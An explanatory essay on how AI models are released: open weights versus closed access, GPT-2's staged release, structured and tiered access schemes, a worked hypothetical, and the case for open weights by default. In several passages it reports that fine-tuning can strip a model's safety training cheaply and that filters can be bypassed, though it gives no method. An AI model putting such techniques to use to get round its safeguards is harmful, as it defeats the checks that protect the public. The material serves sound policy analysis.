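# Tiered access and responsible open release of AI models, and whether they entrench unequal control

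## What it means to release an AI model, fully or in steps

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and computers powerful enough to load them can run and alter the model. Releasing a model means giving people outside the organisation that built it some use of it or some part of it. A model is open-weight if the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. It is closed if the developer keeps the weights and others can use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed host. Many releases fall between the two. In a staged release, the developer opens a model in steps over time, with a decision before each step. Under tiered access, users get different levels of access depending on risk, identity or purpose.

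Developers usually justify these in-between arrangements on safety grounds, and the standing objection is about power. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes a tension between opening models to share power and closing them to limit harm. How sharply these aims conflict depends on what exactly the developer releases.

### What a developer can hand over

Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, sorts the parts of an AI system into overlapping groups. One group is the model itself, meaning the weights and the ability to put questions to it. Another, which includes the training data and test results, helps outsiders judge the model's risks. A third, which includes the training code and settings, helps them rebuild it. Developers may withhold data because of copyright or privacy, and code because of competition or fear of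 misuse.

Someone using a chat page can type a request and read the answer. An application programming interface (API) lets other software send requests to the model, so programmers can build products on it. Some APIs also let programmers fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples, but only on the provider's machines and under the provider's rules. Programmers who have the model's weights can do all of this unobserved on private hardware, study the model's internal workings and pass copies to others.

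| What the developer provides | Run | Inspect the internals | Fine-tune | Copy | Train again from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat page | On the provider's servers | No | No | No | No |
| API | On the provider's servers | Only what the provider exposes | If the provider offers it | No | No |
| Weights | On any suitable hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weights, training data and training code | On any suitable hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough computing power |

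Most downloadable models are not open-source, though people often call them that. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight if outsiders get the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run it. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI is more demanding. As summarised in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), it requires the weights, the code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it, all under open-source licences. This definition is disputed, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves the term "fully open source" for systems released with the data itself.

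How open a release is depends on its licence as well as its components. Open-source software licences allow nearly any use, commercial or not. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model under its own licence. Willison (2026) quotes a clause that requires a business that sells access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, if its group revenue passes 20 million dollars over any twelve months. Willison credits the company for consistently writing "open weight" rather than "open source".

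### Why published weights cannot come back

A model's weights are a file, and once anyone may download it, copies soon exist in places the developer doesn't know about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts, therefore treats open-weight release as irreversible. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a developer can keep a model closed and release its weights later, but can't reverse the release.

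According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, set rate limits, block users, update the safeguards and shut the model down, but loses all of these controls over any copy that someone downloads. The developer can still ask hosting sites to take the file down, which makes new copies harder to find but doesn't affect existing ones. This permanence benefits people who build on open weights. As AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, observes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026), no provider can change or retire the model they are using.

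Giving a model's weights only to approved people is a weak compromise. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, first offered a hosted version in 2022 before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked twelve days later. Solaiman considers gated downloads unreliable for this reason, but still of some use because they make sharing at least a little harder.

Hosting a model does not fully secure it either. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers stripped a closed model of its safety training through the provider's own fine-tuning service. A provider can notice such an attack only if it is monitoring for it, but it can then cut the attacker off, which nobody can do for a downloaded copy. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, a statement by experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) likewise write that closed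 models in general do not deliver the safety people expect of them without adequate monitoring and enforcement.

### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman arranges release methods in six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Nobody outside the developer can access a fully closed system, and its existence may be secret. DeepMind's language model Gopher was closed, although DeepMind announced it publicly. The second level is gradual or staged release. The third is hosted access, where people use the model through a simple interface, as with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. The fourth is API access, as with OpenAI's GPT-3, and the fifth is a downloadable model. In a fully open system, the sixth level, every component is public. For example, the volunteer collective EleutherAI published its GPT-J model along with its training dataset, and the BigScience project, a community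 of more than a thousand researchers, developed its BLOOM model in the open.

Outside audits and research get easier towards the open end of the range, but misuse gets harder to control. Staged release doesn't fit the range neatly, because it describes timing, while the other levels describe what people can access at a given moment. A model can also move from one level to another. Developers can restrict who gets access to a hosted model, an API or a download, so knowing a model's level isn't enough to know who can use it.

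In Solaiman's survey of releases from 2018 to 2022, the language models near the open end mostly had fewer than six billion parameters (individual weights, whose number is the usual measure of a model's size), and large companies tended to keep their more powerful models closed. Size is now a poor guide to whether a model is open. The model card for Moonshot AI's open-weight *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a score of 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks, against 88.8 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. The shorter the lag, the less time restrictions on closed models can delay wider access to that ability.

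Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, developed a theory for the middle of the range in *Structured Access* (2022). The paper starts from the observation that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use. A developer can therefore let people use the tool while keeping the information. Structured access means offering a model through an interface the provider controls, so that the provider can monitor, limit and withdraw its use. Shevlane divides the necessary controls into those on use, which govern what each user may ask the model to do, and those on modification and reproduction, which keep users from removing the controls on use.

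Shevlane argues that know-how cannot be divided into a safe part to publish and a dangerous part to hold back. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its researchers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. With GPT-3, by contrast, every request passed through OpenAI's servers, so the company could allow some uses, forbid others such as spam, and judge sensitive ones case by case.

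The obvious objection is that all this gives the developer power. Shevlane replies that publishing weights gives each user the freedom to use the model but no say over how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could take over the decisions about access. This reply seems right about what is possible, but it leaves those decisions to the developer until somebody sets up such a body.

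### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was releasing only a smaller version, less than a tenth the size, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam or abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right. It expected some researchers to reproduce the work anyway, but hoped that few would at first, leaving time for discussion.

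In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It began using the label "staged release" in May, when, as MIT Technology Review recounts, it revised its stance.

| Date (2019) | Version published | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI withholds the larger versions, the dataset and the training code |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI starts sharing the two largest versions with selected partners |
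| August | 774 million | OpenAI says it has spoken with more than five groups that replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI completes the release |

Four research organisations studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI as trusted partners, meaning organisations that get a restricted model before the general public. In a Cornell University study, people rated the credibility of text from the largest version at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the second largest and 6.07 for the third. The small difference between the two largest versions made OpenAI more willing to release the largest one. However, a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the largest version's output, which the company thought was too low for the detector to be used alone.

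OpenAI's decisions also depended on whether others could replicate its models. In May it judged that many others could already train something like the 355-million-parameter version. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. The argument was stronger by November because students at Brown University had published a similar model in August.

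OpenAI concluded that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and that staged release combined with sharing among partners was worth repeating. Its report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), also called for better ways to weigh risks before publication and a system that would vet partners once for several models. It called for more contact between laboratories as well, because OpenAI had mostly been unable to find out how far others had got.

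Nine months with little sign of misuse are weak evidence that staged release improves safety. OpenAI was monitoring public forums, and it acknowledged in its report that states and skilled criminal groups are hard to observe. No one could tell whether the delay had prevented harm or harm had never been likely. Shevlane does not count GPT-2's release as structured access, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including useful tasks, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it freely.

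### Three decisions in one

In 2019, OpenAI decided to keep the full GPT-2 closed for a while and chose which partners could use it in the meantime. It took outside advice but didn't need anyone's permission. The case involves three separate questions: whether a model may be open, who may use it if it is not, and who the gatekeeper is, meaning who decides the first two.

Debates about release tend to mix up the question of which models should be open with the question of who should choose the users of closed ones. A person can agree that a model good at breaking into computer systems should stay closed, and still object to its maker choosing which firms can use it for defence. Someone else might trust the maker to choose the users but want lawmakers to decide which models may be open.

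*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks the second decision, who gets access, into which groups get which style of access (asking questions, inspecting, fine-tuning) to which parts of the model. For example, a safety researcher may need to look inside a model that a business customer only needs to query.

Toh and Jain describe three possible gatekeepers, which a country could combine: developers who classify their own models, regulators who set thresholds in law, and an independent body that certifies each classification. They prefer the independent body. In 2024, Bateman and colleagues found that a fairly small number of companies had made most release decisions for highly capable models, largely in private.

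### Downloadable and still out of reach

Publishing a model's weights lets people have the model, but those without a suitable computer gain little. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish availability, whether a developer has released a component, from accessibility, whether people can use it. Accessibility depends on resources (hardware, electricity, money), technical usability (skill, interfaces, licences) and utility (for instance, whether the model works well in the user's language).

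Their figures for early 2025 show how much the first of these can matter. Running a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, took at least eight specialised processors, which together cost about 200,000 dollars. Running it at its original precision took around 300,000 dollars' worth, not counting servers and staff. DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needed about 256,000 dollars' worth. Kimi K3 needs even more hardware. Its files take up roughly 1.56 terabytes, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors.

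Few people can buy that, but others can rent from someone who has. On the day Willison wrote, seven providers were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter. The weights of a very large model can therefore be useful to people who never run it themselves, because they can switch hosts if they are unhappy with one, though they still depend on a host. *Beyond Release* also mentions a smaller option, an eight-billion-parameter model that was trained to imitate a larger one from DeepSeek and runs on a personal computer.

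Suppose two hospitals use AI to summarise patients' notes. The first rents a closed model through an API. It pays by use, needs no special hardware, and benefits at once when the developer fixes a fault. But the developer can replace the model without notice, so the hospital may be using a different model in autumn from the one its doctors checked in spring. The developer can also raise the price or block the account. The second hospital runs an open-weight model on its own machines. It can keep the version its doctors tested, fine-tune it on local records without sending them outside the hospital, and refuse updates. But it must pay for the hardware and engineers, and find and fix faults itself.

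The first hospital faces asymmetric control, a lasting difference between those who can run, inspect, change or withdraw a model and those who can only use it on another's terms. A contract with a fixed version and a long notice period would narrow the difference. If a rule or practice also made it harder for anyone to displace the developer, that would be entrenchment, which needs separate evidence. The second hospital avoids only part of the asymmetry, because its copy will not improve unless its own engineers improve it, and the developer may keep the next model closed.

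## The case for granting openness in tiers

When a developer publishes a model's weights openly, a hospital can run the model on its own machines, but people who want to strip out the safeguards can download the same file. Supporters of tiers therefore want the breadth of access to depend on what a model can do. They also want evidence of safety before the weights are published, because nobody can undo publication.

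Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave an early and full statement of this position in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They argued only that some highly capable models will be too risky to open, "at least initially". By highly capable models they meant those that can do a broad range of mental tasks, often as well as a person or better. They were concerned with extreme risks, meaning serious physical harm or disruption to the basic functions of society. They did not say that any model was already too risky to open in 2023, and they declined to predict when one would be. They thought openness had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI.

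Seger and colleagues base their argument on a comparison with open-source software, where publication has generally helped defenders. When someone finds a bug in published code, a maintainer can usually fix it easily and users can install the fix. They expect this to work less well for powerful models. Anyone who has the weights can switch off the safeguards, train in new abilities and search for weaknesses for as long as they like. Defenders need a lot of time and money to understand a flaw in a model, and they often find no simple fix. If they do find one, nobody can force people with old copies to install it, including attackers who benefit from the flaw.

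The other half of the argument is that people can get much of what they want from openness in less risky ways. Outside testers can probe a model through an API, and chosen research groups can get deeper access. People can also benefit from a model that they never run. Seger and colleagues give the example of a drug-discovery system that could also be used to find new toxins. It could stay in a controlled laboratory while everyone gets the medicines. They admit that testers without the full materials will miss some bugs, and that developers may end up deciding what academics can study through the access they permit.

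Seger and colleagues also saw that tiers could serve the people who run them. Companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage, and a laboratory with too many requests for access might favour researchers who help its business. They therefore suggested that a body representing several interests should mediate researchers' access. For Britain, they suggested the Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of today's AISI.

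### What a developer would have to show

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) developed the idea into a scheme in *Beyond the Binary*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They objected that no common standard existed for deciding which advanced models could be open. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, anyone could download DeepSeek's R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined index of capability tests in July 2025. Özcan and colleagues concede that the index does not match Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests, so the comparison cannot show that R1 was equally dangerous. But it does illustrate how little one company's caution achieves if another company applies none. Meta had a safety framework, yet it released the weights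 of Llama 4 without publishing any assessment against it.

Özcan and colleagues would have AI safety institutes, not developers, set the risk thresholds and document how to test for them. These institutes are the government bodies that test advanced models. Formal international standards would be better in principle, but the bodies that write them move too slowly. The institutes have different priorities, however. Britain's concentrated on the most advanced models, Singapore's seemed more interested in particular applications, and the future of the American one was uncertain. Since people can download an open model anywhere, the institutes would need to agree at least roughly on what counts as dangerous.

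Specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry would help set the thresholds, and the choice of specialists matters. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports from 2025 on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies looked mainly at specialised tools for tasks such as designing proteins, and found that these could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen by themselves. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, looked at general language models and warned that they were fast approaching experts' performance in biology. Both agreed that making a biological weapon still took considerable expertise. Even so, an official who read only the first report might settle for monitoring, while one who read only the second might want restrictions now.

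One remedy they propose is a standing panel like the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly reviews advances in chemistry that could affect the treaty. Another is to pair the safety institutes with security agencies, so that classified information can shape the tests. The institutes would turn secret findings into guidance that others could use. If that guidance set a threshold, outsiders would have to trust the evidence behind it without seeing it.

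A developer who wanted to publish weights would then present a safety case, a structured document that makes precise claims about safety, gives evidence for them and explains how the evidence supports them. AISI has developed safety cases for AI. Filters and monitoring can count as evidence only for a hosted model, so a safety claim about published weights has to hold no matter who has them.

Seger and colleagues therefore want testers to be able to fine-tune a model before release, to find out what others could turn it into. They note that the first version of Stable Diffusion had a safety filter that users easily disabled, after which Stability AI began removing inappropriate images from the training data instead. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. They conclude that testing the published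 model reveals little about the versions other people will make from it, and they would ask whether its safeguards survive deliberate fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it, and standard tests often missed the damage.

Nobody can test every possible modification, so a safety case can show at most that testers with a stated budget and stated skills tried to make the model dangerous and failed. Someone still has to judge whether real attackers would try harder. New techniques may eventually make a safety case easier to build. Özcan and colleagues describe training that resists tampering, encryption that lets only authorised users modify a model, and "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge while keeping useful abilities. They consider all three promising but at an early stage.

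### Vetted downloads, sandboxes and models that never qualify

Under the scheme Özcan and colleagues propose, most models would stay freely downloadable. A model that exceeds the safety thresholds but has clear scientific value could be released only to approved researchers. The precedents are dbGaP, an American archive of genetic and health data, and UK Biobank, which holds similar data on British volunteers. Both vet applicants and hold those they admit to security standards. For wider and less risky experiments, Özcan and colleagues propose sandboxes, closed computing environments in which researchers work with a model without receiving its weights.

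The comparison with biomedical archives works well for vetting but less well for leaks. Archives have long practice in judging whether an applicant is a real researcher with a real purpose, and a university that breaks the rules can lose its access. But a leaked health record mainly harms the person it describes, whereas anyone who finds a leaked model can use it. Seger and colleagues suggest putting a unique fingerprint in each copy, which could identify whoever leaked it but would not undo the leak. For the most dangerous models, a sandbox therefore looks safer than a vetted download, which reverses the order that Özcan and colleagues propose. However, researchers could make only the changes that the sandbox allowed.

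Tiered access costs money because someone has to vet applicants, monitor use and maintain the computers. Özcan and colleagues think that developers who believe in openness should be ready to pay for this. They add that such developers could also help people use existing open models, instead of publishing ever more powerful ones.

They then ask whether some future models will be too capable for any safe tier of openness, "leaving most of the world without access to them". They treat this as a natural consequence of a sound policy, and possibly the safest course. They conclude that a model that cannot be released safely must not be released at all, which is a frank position for supporters of tiers. Seger and colleagues' phrase "at least initially" suggests that models can become more open as safeguards improve and society gets better at coping with misuse. But some models may never become fully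 open, and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

### Who would run the tiers

The proposals differ most over who makes the decisions. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, leave them with the developer but want the reasons recorded. Their main tool is the Access Assessment Matrix, which lists four groups of users (governments and safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public) against four forms of access (a chat page, an API, a fine-tuning service and downloadable weights). In each cell, the developer records whether strong evidence indicates that access would be safe and beneficial, more research is needed, or the evidence suggests that the harm would outweigh the benefit.

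A published matrix would let outsiders see, for example, that a company trusts auditors but not academics with fine-tuning, and ask why. Kembery and Reed also want developers to commit in advance to the conditions under which they will widen access ("roll-forward") or withdraw it ("roll-back"), and to name who is accountable. If the evidence is unclear, the developer could first give a group access through a closely monitored API. In 2024 the leading companies had little of this in place. For instance, OpenAI's safety framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted.

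The obvious weakness is that the developer fills in the cells. A written record makes bad decisions easier to criticise but doesn't prevent them. Kembery and Reed acknowledge that a company may gain customers from a kind of access that also helps malicious users. They also worry that badly run access policies could weaken support for legislation without making anyone safer.

Toh and Jain would hand the decision to regulating bodies. Their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model has a tier for learning, where open weights and anonymous use are fine; a tier for exploration, where users register and the checks tighten as capability rises; and a frontier tier, which only vetted organisations may use and whose weights nobody may publish. The regulator rates each system on its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety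 (S). The highest of the four ratings decides the tier:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

A mathematics tutor that can work for hours unsupervised therefore falls in a high tier, however harmless its purpose. The rule is cautious, and rating errors make it more so. Suppose a system belongs in the middle tier on all four ratings, and each rating has a one in ten chance of wrongly placing it in the top tier. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one rating places it there is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent.

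Toh and Jain describe the breadth of access as a number X, from 0 (nobody has access) to 1 (anyone can download the model anonymously). Their scheme requires X ≤ B(C, A, D, S), where the limit B never rises as a system becomes more capable, more autonomous or more consequential, and never falls as it is shown to be safer. B is the widest access at which expected harm stays below a tolerance, R_max, given that control weakens as access widens. The formulas determine which way B can move, but Toh and Jain do not estimate its value. The regulator chooses R_max, so the formulas do not settle the hardest judgement.

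Toh and Jain rate autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or start further agents, and a high score pushes a system towards the frontier tier. Autonomy is hard to rate, though, because much of it comes from the software around the model, which anyone with the weights can add. Regulators will understate what people can do with a model if they rate it as shipped, but if they rate what others could build from it, strong coding models that anyone can already download, such as Kimi K3, would probably belong in the top tier.

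Supporters of tiered access admit that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands. They expect a broad middle tier and vetted access for researchers to reduce this concentration but not eliminate it. They also expect some weights to leak and some developers abroad to publish their models anyway.

Another approach is to open each model in stages. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied when an AI system counts as a digital public good, an open digital resource that serves the UN's development goals. They interviewed 20 experts and surveyed 37 for the United Nations University and the Asian Development Bank. One interviewee, a technical developer, suggested publishing the research papers and general architecture first, then an API, and finally the weights, once people understood the model's safety better. OpenAI staged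 GPT-2 differently, releasing smaller versions before larger ones.

The proposal came from a single interviewee, and other findings in the study conflict with it. Survey respondents rated free access without interference by third parties highest of all the attributes, at 4.70 out of 5. Another interviewee said the whole point of open source is that users don't have to deal with anyone else to exercise their rights. Every tier with a gatekeeper breaks that principle. Stinckwich and colleagues do support managed access where a system depends on sensitive data, as long as written rules cover the conditions, the review procedure and responsibility for misuse.

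Seger and colleagues give stages a clearer purpose. In their version, the developer keeps the model behind an API at each stage and watches how people misuse it before deciding on the next step. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards, Seger and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the weights should stay private, because anyone who downloaded them could remove those safeguards. During the delay, the developer may lose customers to rivals, and the people who would benefit from the release have to wait.

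| Approach | Who decides | What leads to wider access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access Assessment Matrix (Kembery and Reed) | The developer | Evidence that a group can safely have a kind of access | The developer judges its own case |
| Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (Toh and Jain) | Regulating bodies | Lower risk ratings or better evidence of safety | Regulators need reliable tests and cooperation across borders |
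| Opening by stages (an interviewee of Stinckwich and colleagues) | Left open | Better understanding of the model's safety | Nobody in particular decides when a stage is over |

These approaches can work together. Staged release produces evidence, the developer records its conclusions in a matrix, and a regulator can overrule those conclusions. Only the regulator can stop a developer who wants to release a model despite evidence against doing so, which is why Seger and colleagues recommended government enforcement even though they feared that industry might capture it.

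### Mandatory tests without a ban

According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports in July 2026 suggested that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Dozens of technology companies responded by signing an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic was notably absent from the signatories, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). On 27 July Anthropic published a statement by Amodei replying to critics who had accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business.

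Amodei writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using them would not address the danger, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which he says has never been his aim. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, a danger he considers the same whether or not the weights are public. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will pursue the wrong goals. He thinks open-weight models may carry more of this second risk, because their developers lose control of them.

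He proposes mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. The tests would cover cyber and biological risks and alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended. In his view, whether open models are more dangerous, and whether anyone can reduce the danger, should emerge from the tests "rather than be decided in advance". He also wants to keep advanced chips out of China and to stop industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of another company's model.

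Amodei agrees with the industry letter that open weights widen access to the AI economy, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control, and that targeted legal and commercial rules should deal with distillation. He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample is biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence such as a new vaccine would take years to develop and distribute, even in the best case.

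Anthropic sells closed models and competes with free ones, so it has an interest in what the tests demand. The biological example is still a good counterexample to the claim that openness always favours defence, although it doesn't show that any particular open model is dangerous. The harder problem is that the statement does not define "sufficiently capable", specify what result should block a release, or name who would decide. It is also hard to treat open and closed models equally. If testers examine each model as its developer will offer it, only the closed model gets credit for filters and monitoring. If they examine the bare weights, both face the same test, but the closed model may fail because of a danger that its users could never reach.

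Amodei adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, which threaten China too. Without a global agreement, a developer outside the system could publish a model that would have failed the tests.

### One model's path through a tiered scheme

Suppose a company trains Wren, a model with strong coding skills and extensive biology knowledge, and wants to publish its weights. A safety institute sets the thresholds, as Özcan and colleagues propose. A regulator assigns the tier using Toh and Jain's rule, and the company records its access decisions in Kembery and Reed's matrix. The numbers in this example are invented, and D1 to D14 mark where someone has discretion.

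**Evaluation.** The institute chooses a test for biological risk (D1). People without laboratory training plan a harmless procedure that needs some of the same skills as a dangerous one. Half of them use Wren, and the rest use a search engine and existing open models, so the difference between the groups measures marginal risk. The institute has set the limit at ten percentage points of extra success (D2). Wren refuses many of the questions and adds only four points. The testers then decide to spend a week and $5,000 training the refusals away (D3), and the gain rises to twelve points, with a margin of error of five points.

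The true figure could therefore be as low as seven, which is within the limit, or as high as seventeen, which is not. Whether Wren can be open depends on who bears the burden of proof (D4). Wren can be open if the regulator has to show that it is dangerous, but not if the company has to show that it is safe. The scheme puts the burden on the company here, because it holds that openness should follow demonstrated safety.

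**Tier.** The regulator rates Wren in the middle tier for its field and declared use, but in the frontier tier for capability because of the biology result. For autonomy, the regulator must choose whether to rate the assistant the company describes, which stops for approval, or the agent the testers built from Wren, which ran unsupervised for a day (D5). Either choice leaves Wren in the frontier tier, because one frontier rating is enough. The regulator could let the company publish a version without the biological knowledge immediately (D6), but prefers to restrict the whole model until someone has tested such a version.

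**Admission.** The company proposes to give the weights to government institutes, fine-tuning access to auditors, a sandbox to approved biologists and a filtered chat page to the public, and the regulator approves (D7). Ninety groups apply for twenty places in the sandbox, including a vaccine company that already buys other services from Wren's developer and a small university laboratory in a country without a safety institute. The reviewers look at each group's proposed use, past work and funding. They must decide whether the laboratory's short record counts against it (D8) and rank the applicants who pass (D9). A developer could favour its customer without breaking any written rule. An independent panel would have less reason to do so, but it would still have to turn most applicants away.

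**Review.** After six months, the logs show that one user got round the filters on the chat page and that the company closed the gap within a day. Someone has to decide whether this counts as an incident (D10) and whether to suspend the user, who says she was testing the safeguards (D11). Even the successful fix is a reason to keep the weights private, by the reasoning of Seger and colleagues, because a person with a downloaded copy could leave the fix out.

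**Wider release.** The company retrains Wren without the most hazardous biology texts. After the same attempt to remove its safeguards, the new version adds three points, give or take four, so even the highest plausible figure is within the limit. Meanwhile, another developer has published the weights of a similar model, and the institute must decide whether to give that model to the comparison group (D12). Doing so would shrink Wren's marginal risk without making anyone safer, and one careless release would have loosened the rule for every later model. Not doing so could mean holding back a model for abilities that people can already get by downloading another.

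The regulator then judges whether the evidence is good enough for an irreversible step (D13), and gives permission. The company makes the last decision (D14). The formula X ≤ B limits how open a model may be, but sets no minimum. The company could have bound itself in advance with a roll-forward commitment of the kind Kembery and Reed recommend. If it did not, it can keep selling access to Wren and never publish the weights, even though the model has passed every test.

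## The case for open weights by default

Wren's developer had to show that the model was safe before it could publish the weights, so an unclear test result kept them private. Supporters of open weights by default would reverse the burden of proof, letting a developer publish any model unless somebody had strong evidence that doing so would cause serious harm. Few of them want every model published regardless of what it can do, and some would accept compulsory testing. They disagree with supporters of tiered access about what to do when the evidence is weak and how dangerous restriction itself might be.

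### Howard's argument from unequal power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, set out the danger of restriction in July 2023. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was replying to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps a licence to release or even develop them. Many of its authors, he noted, had connections to OpenAI or Google. His argument has six premises:

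1. AI may become by far the most powerful technology in history. Howard does not predict this. If progress stalls instead, he thinks licensing would be at worst unnecessary and would give some companies undue influence over their regulator, and "we can live with it".
2. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will do no harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. The only way to rule out misuse is to keep people away from the model itself and offer them a narrow service, such as ChatGPT.
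3. People with the full model have far more power than people with the service. They can fine-tune it, study its internal workings and use it to build better models, so their lead grows.
4. Restrictions will not stop determined people. Thieves can get the weights through bribery, blackmail or hacking, and a large company or a government can afford to train its own model, which Howard thought would cost about 100 million dollars.
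5. Full access therefore ends up with a few companies, governments and criminals, while everyone else has only the service. Such large differences in power have historically led to violence and subjugation, and this one may be impossible to undo.
6. Society is safer if everyone has the full model, because most people are not malicious and can use it to find and counter threats from those who are.

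Howard concludes that governments should regulate how people use models, not who may develop or publish them. People would be liable for harm they do with AI, and would have to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure. Governments would also tighten security around chemical laboratories and DNA printers. He writes that securing every DNA printer would be a big job, but smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers. He particularly distrusts licensing, because a board with the final say over who may build models could become the most powerful group in the world.

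The conclusion depends on the claim that wide access makes society safer. Someone who accepts all the other premises could still prefer restriction as the lesser danger, or want public control over the few who have full access. Howard supports the claim mainly by analogy with open-source software, where many people find and fix faults, and with the Enlightenment, when societies began to take the risk of giving everyone an education and the vote.

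The main reply is that wide access also arms attackers, and a few are enough to do great harm. If a billion people had the full model and one in a million wanted to kill on a large scale, there would be a thousand potential attackers. Whether everyone else could stop them depends on the kind of attack. A software company can often release a fix within days, but in Amodei's example of a weaponized virus, a vaccine takes years. Howard's best answer is that an attacker also needs a laboratory, and that AI can help defenders identify which laboratories and machines to secure. This works only if defenders secure them before the dangerous model is released, and a rule of publishing by default doesn't require developers to wait until that is done.

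There is also some tension within the argument, because full access becomes less exclusive as weights become easier to copy. Howard's own list of the people who would have it includes anyone with a friend willing to pass on a copy. But a hospital or a university could do little with an illegal copy, so theft would still leave most law-abiding users without full access.

Howard thought regulation could wait, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 percent. That part of the essay is less convincing now. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) recounts that on 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Faster progress weakens the case for waiting, but it also makes Howard's main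 worry more urgent, because that worry is about what happens if AI becomes very powerful.

### Evidence before restriction

Howard also observed that an open model could never offer the safety guarantees of a closed one, even if developers trained the two identically. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, turns this into an argument about fairness. A closed developer keeps custody of its model, so it can fairly easily comply with rules on licensing, exports or liability for what others do with it. A developer that publishes weights gives up custody but may face the same rules.

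The commentator adds that exempting smaller or cheaper models does not solve the problem, because a developer near the frontier whose next model crosses the threshold suddenly takes on a liability that nobody can estimate. Courts and agencies also have to decide what counts as reasonable care, and the customs they can look to come mostly from closed developers.

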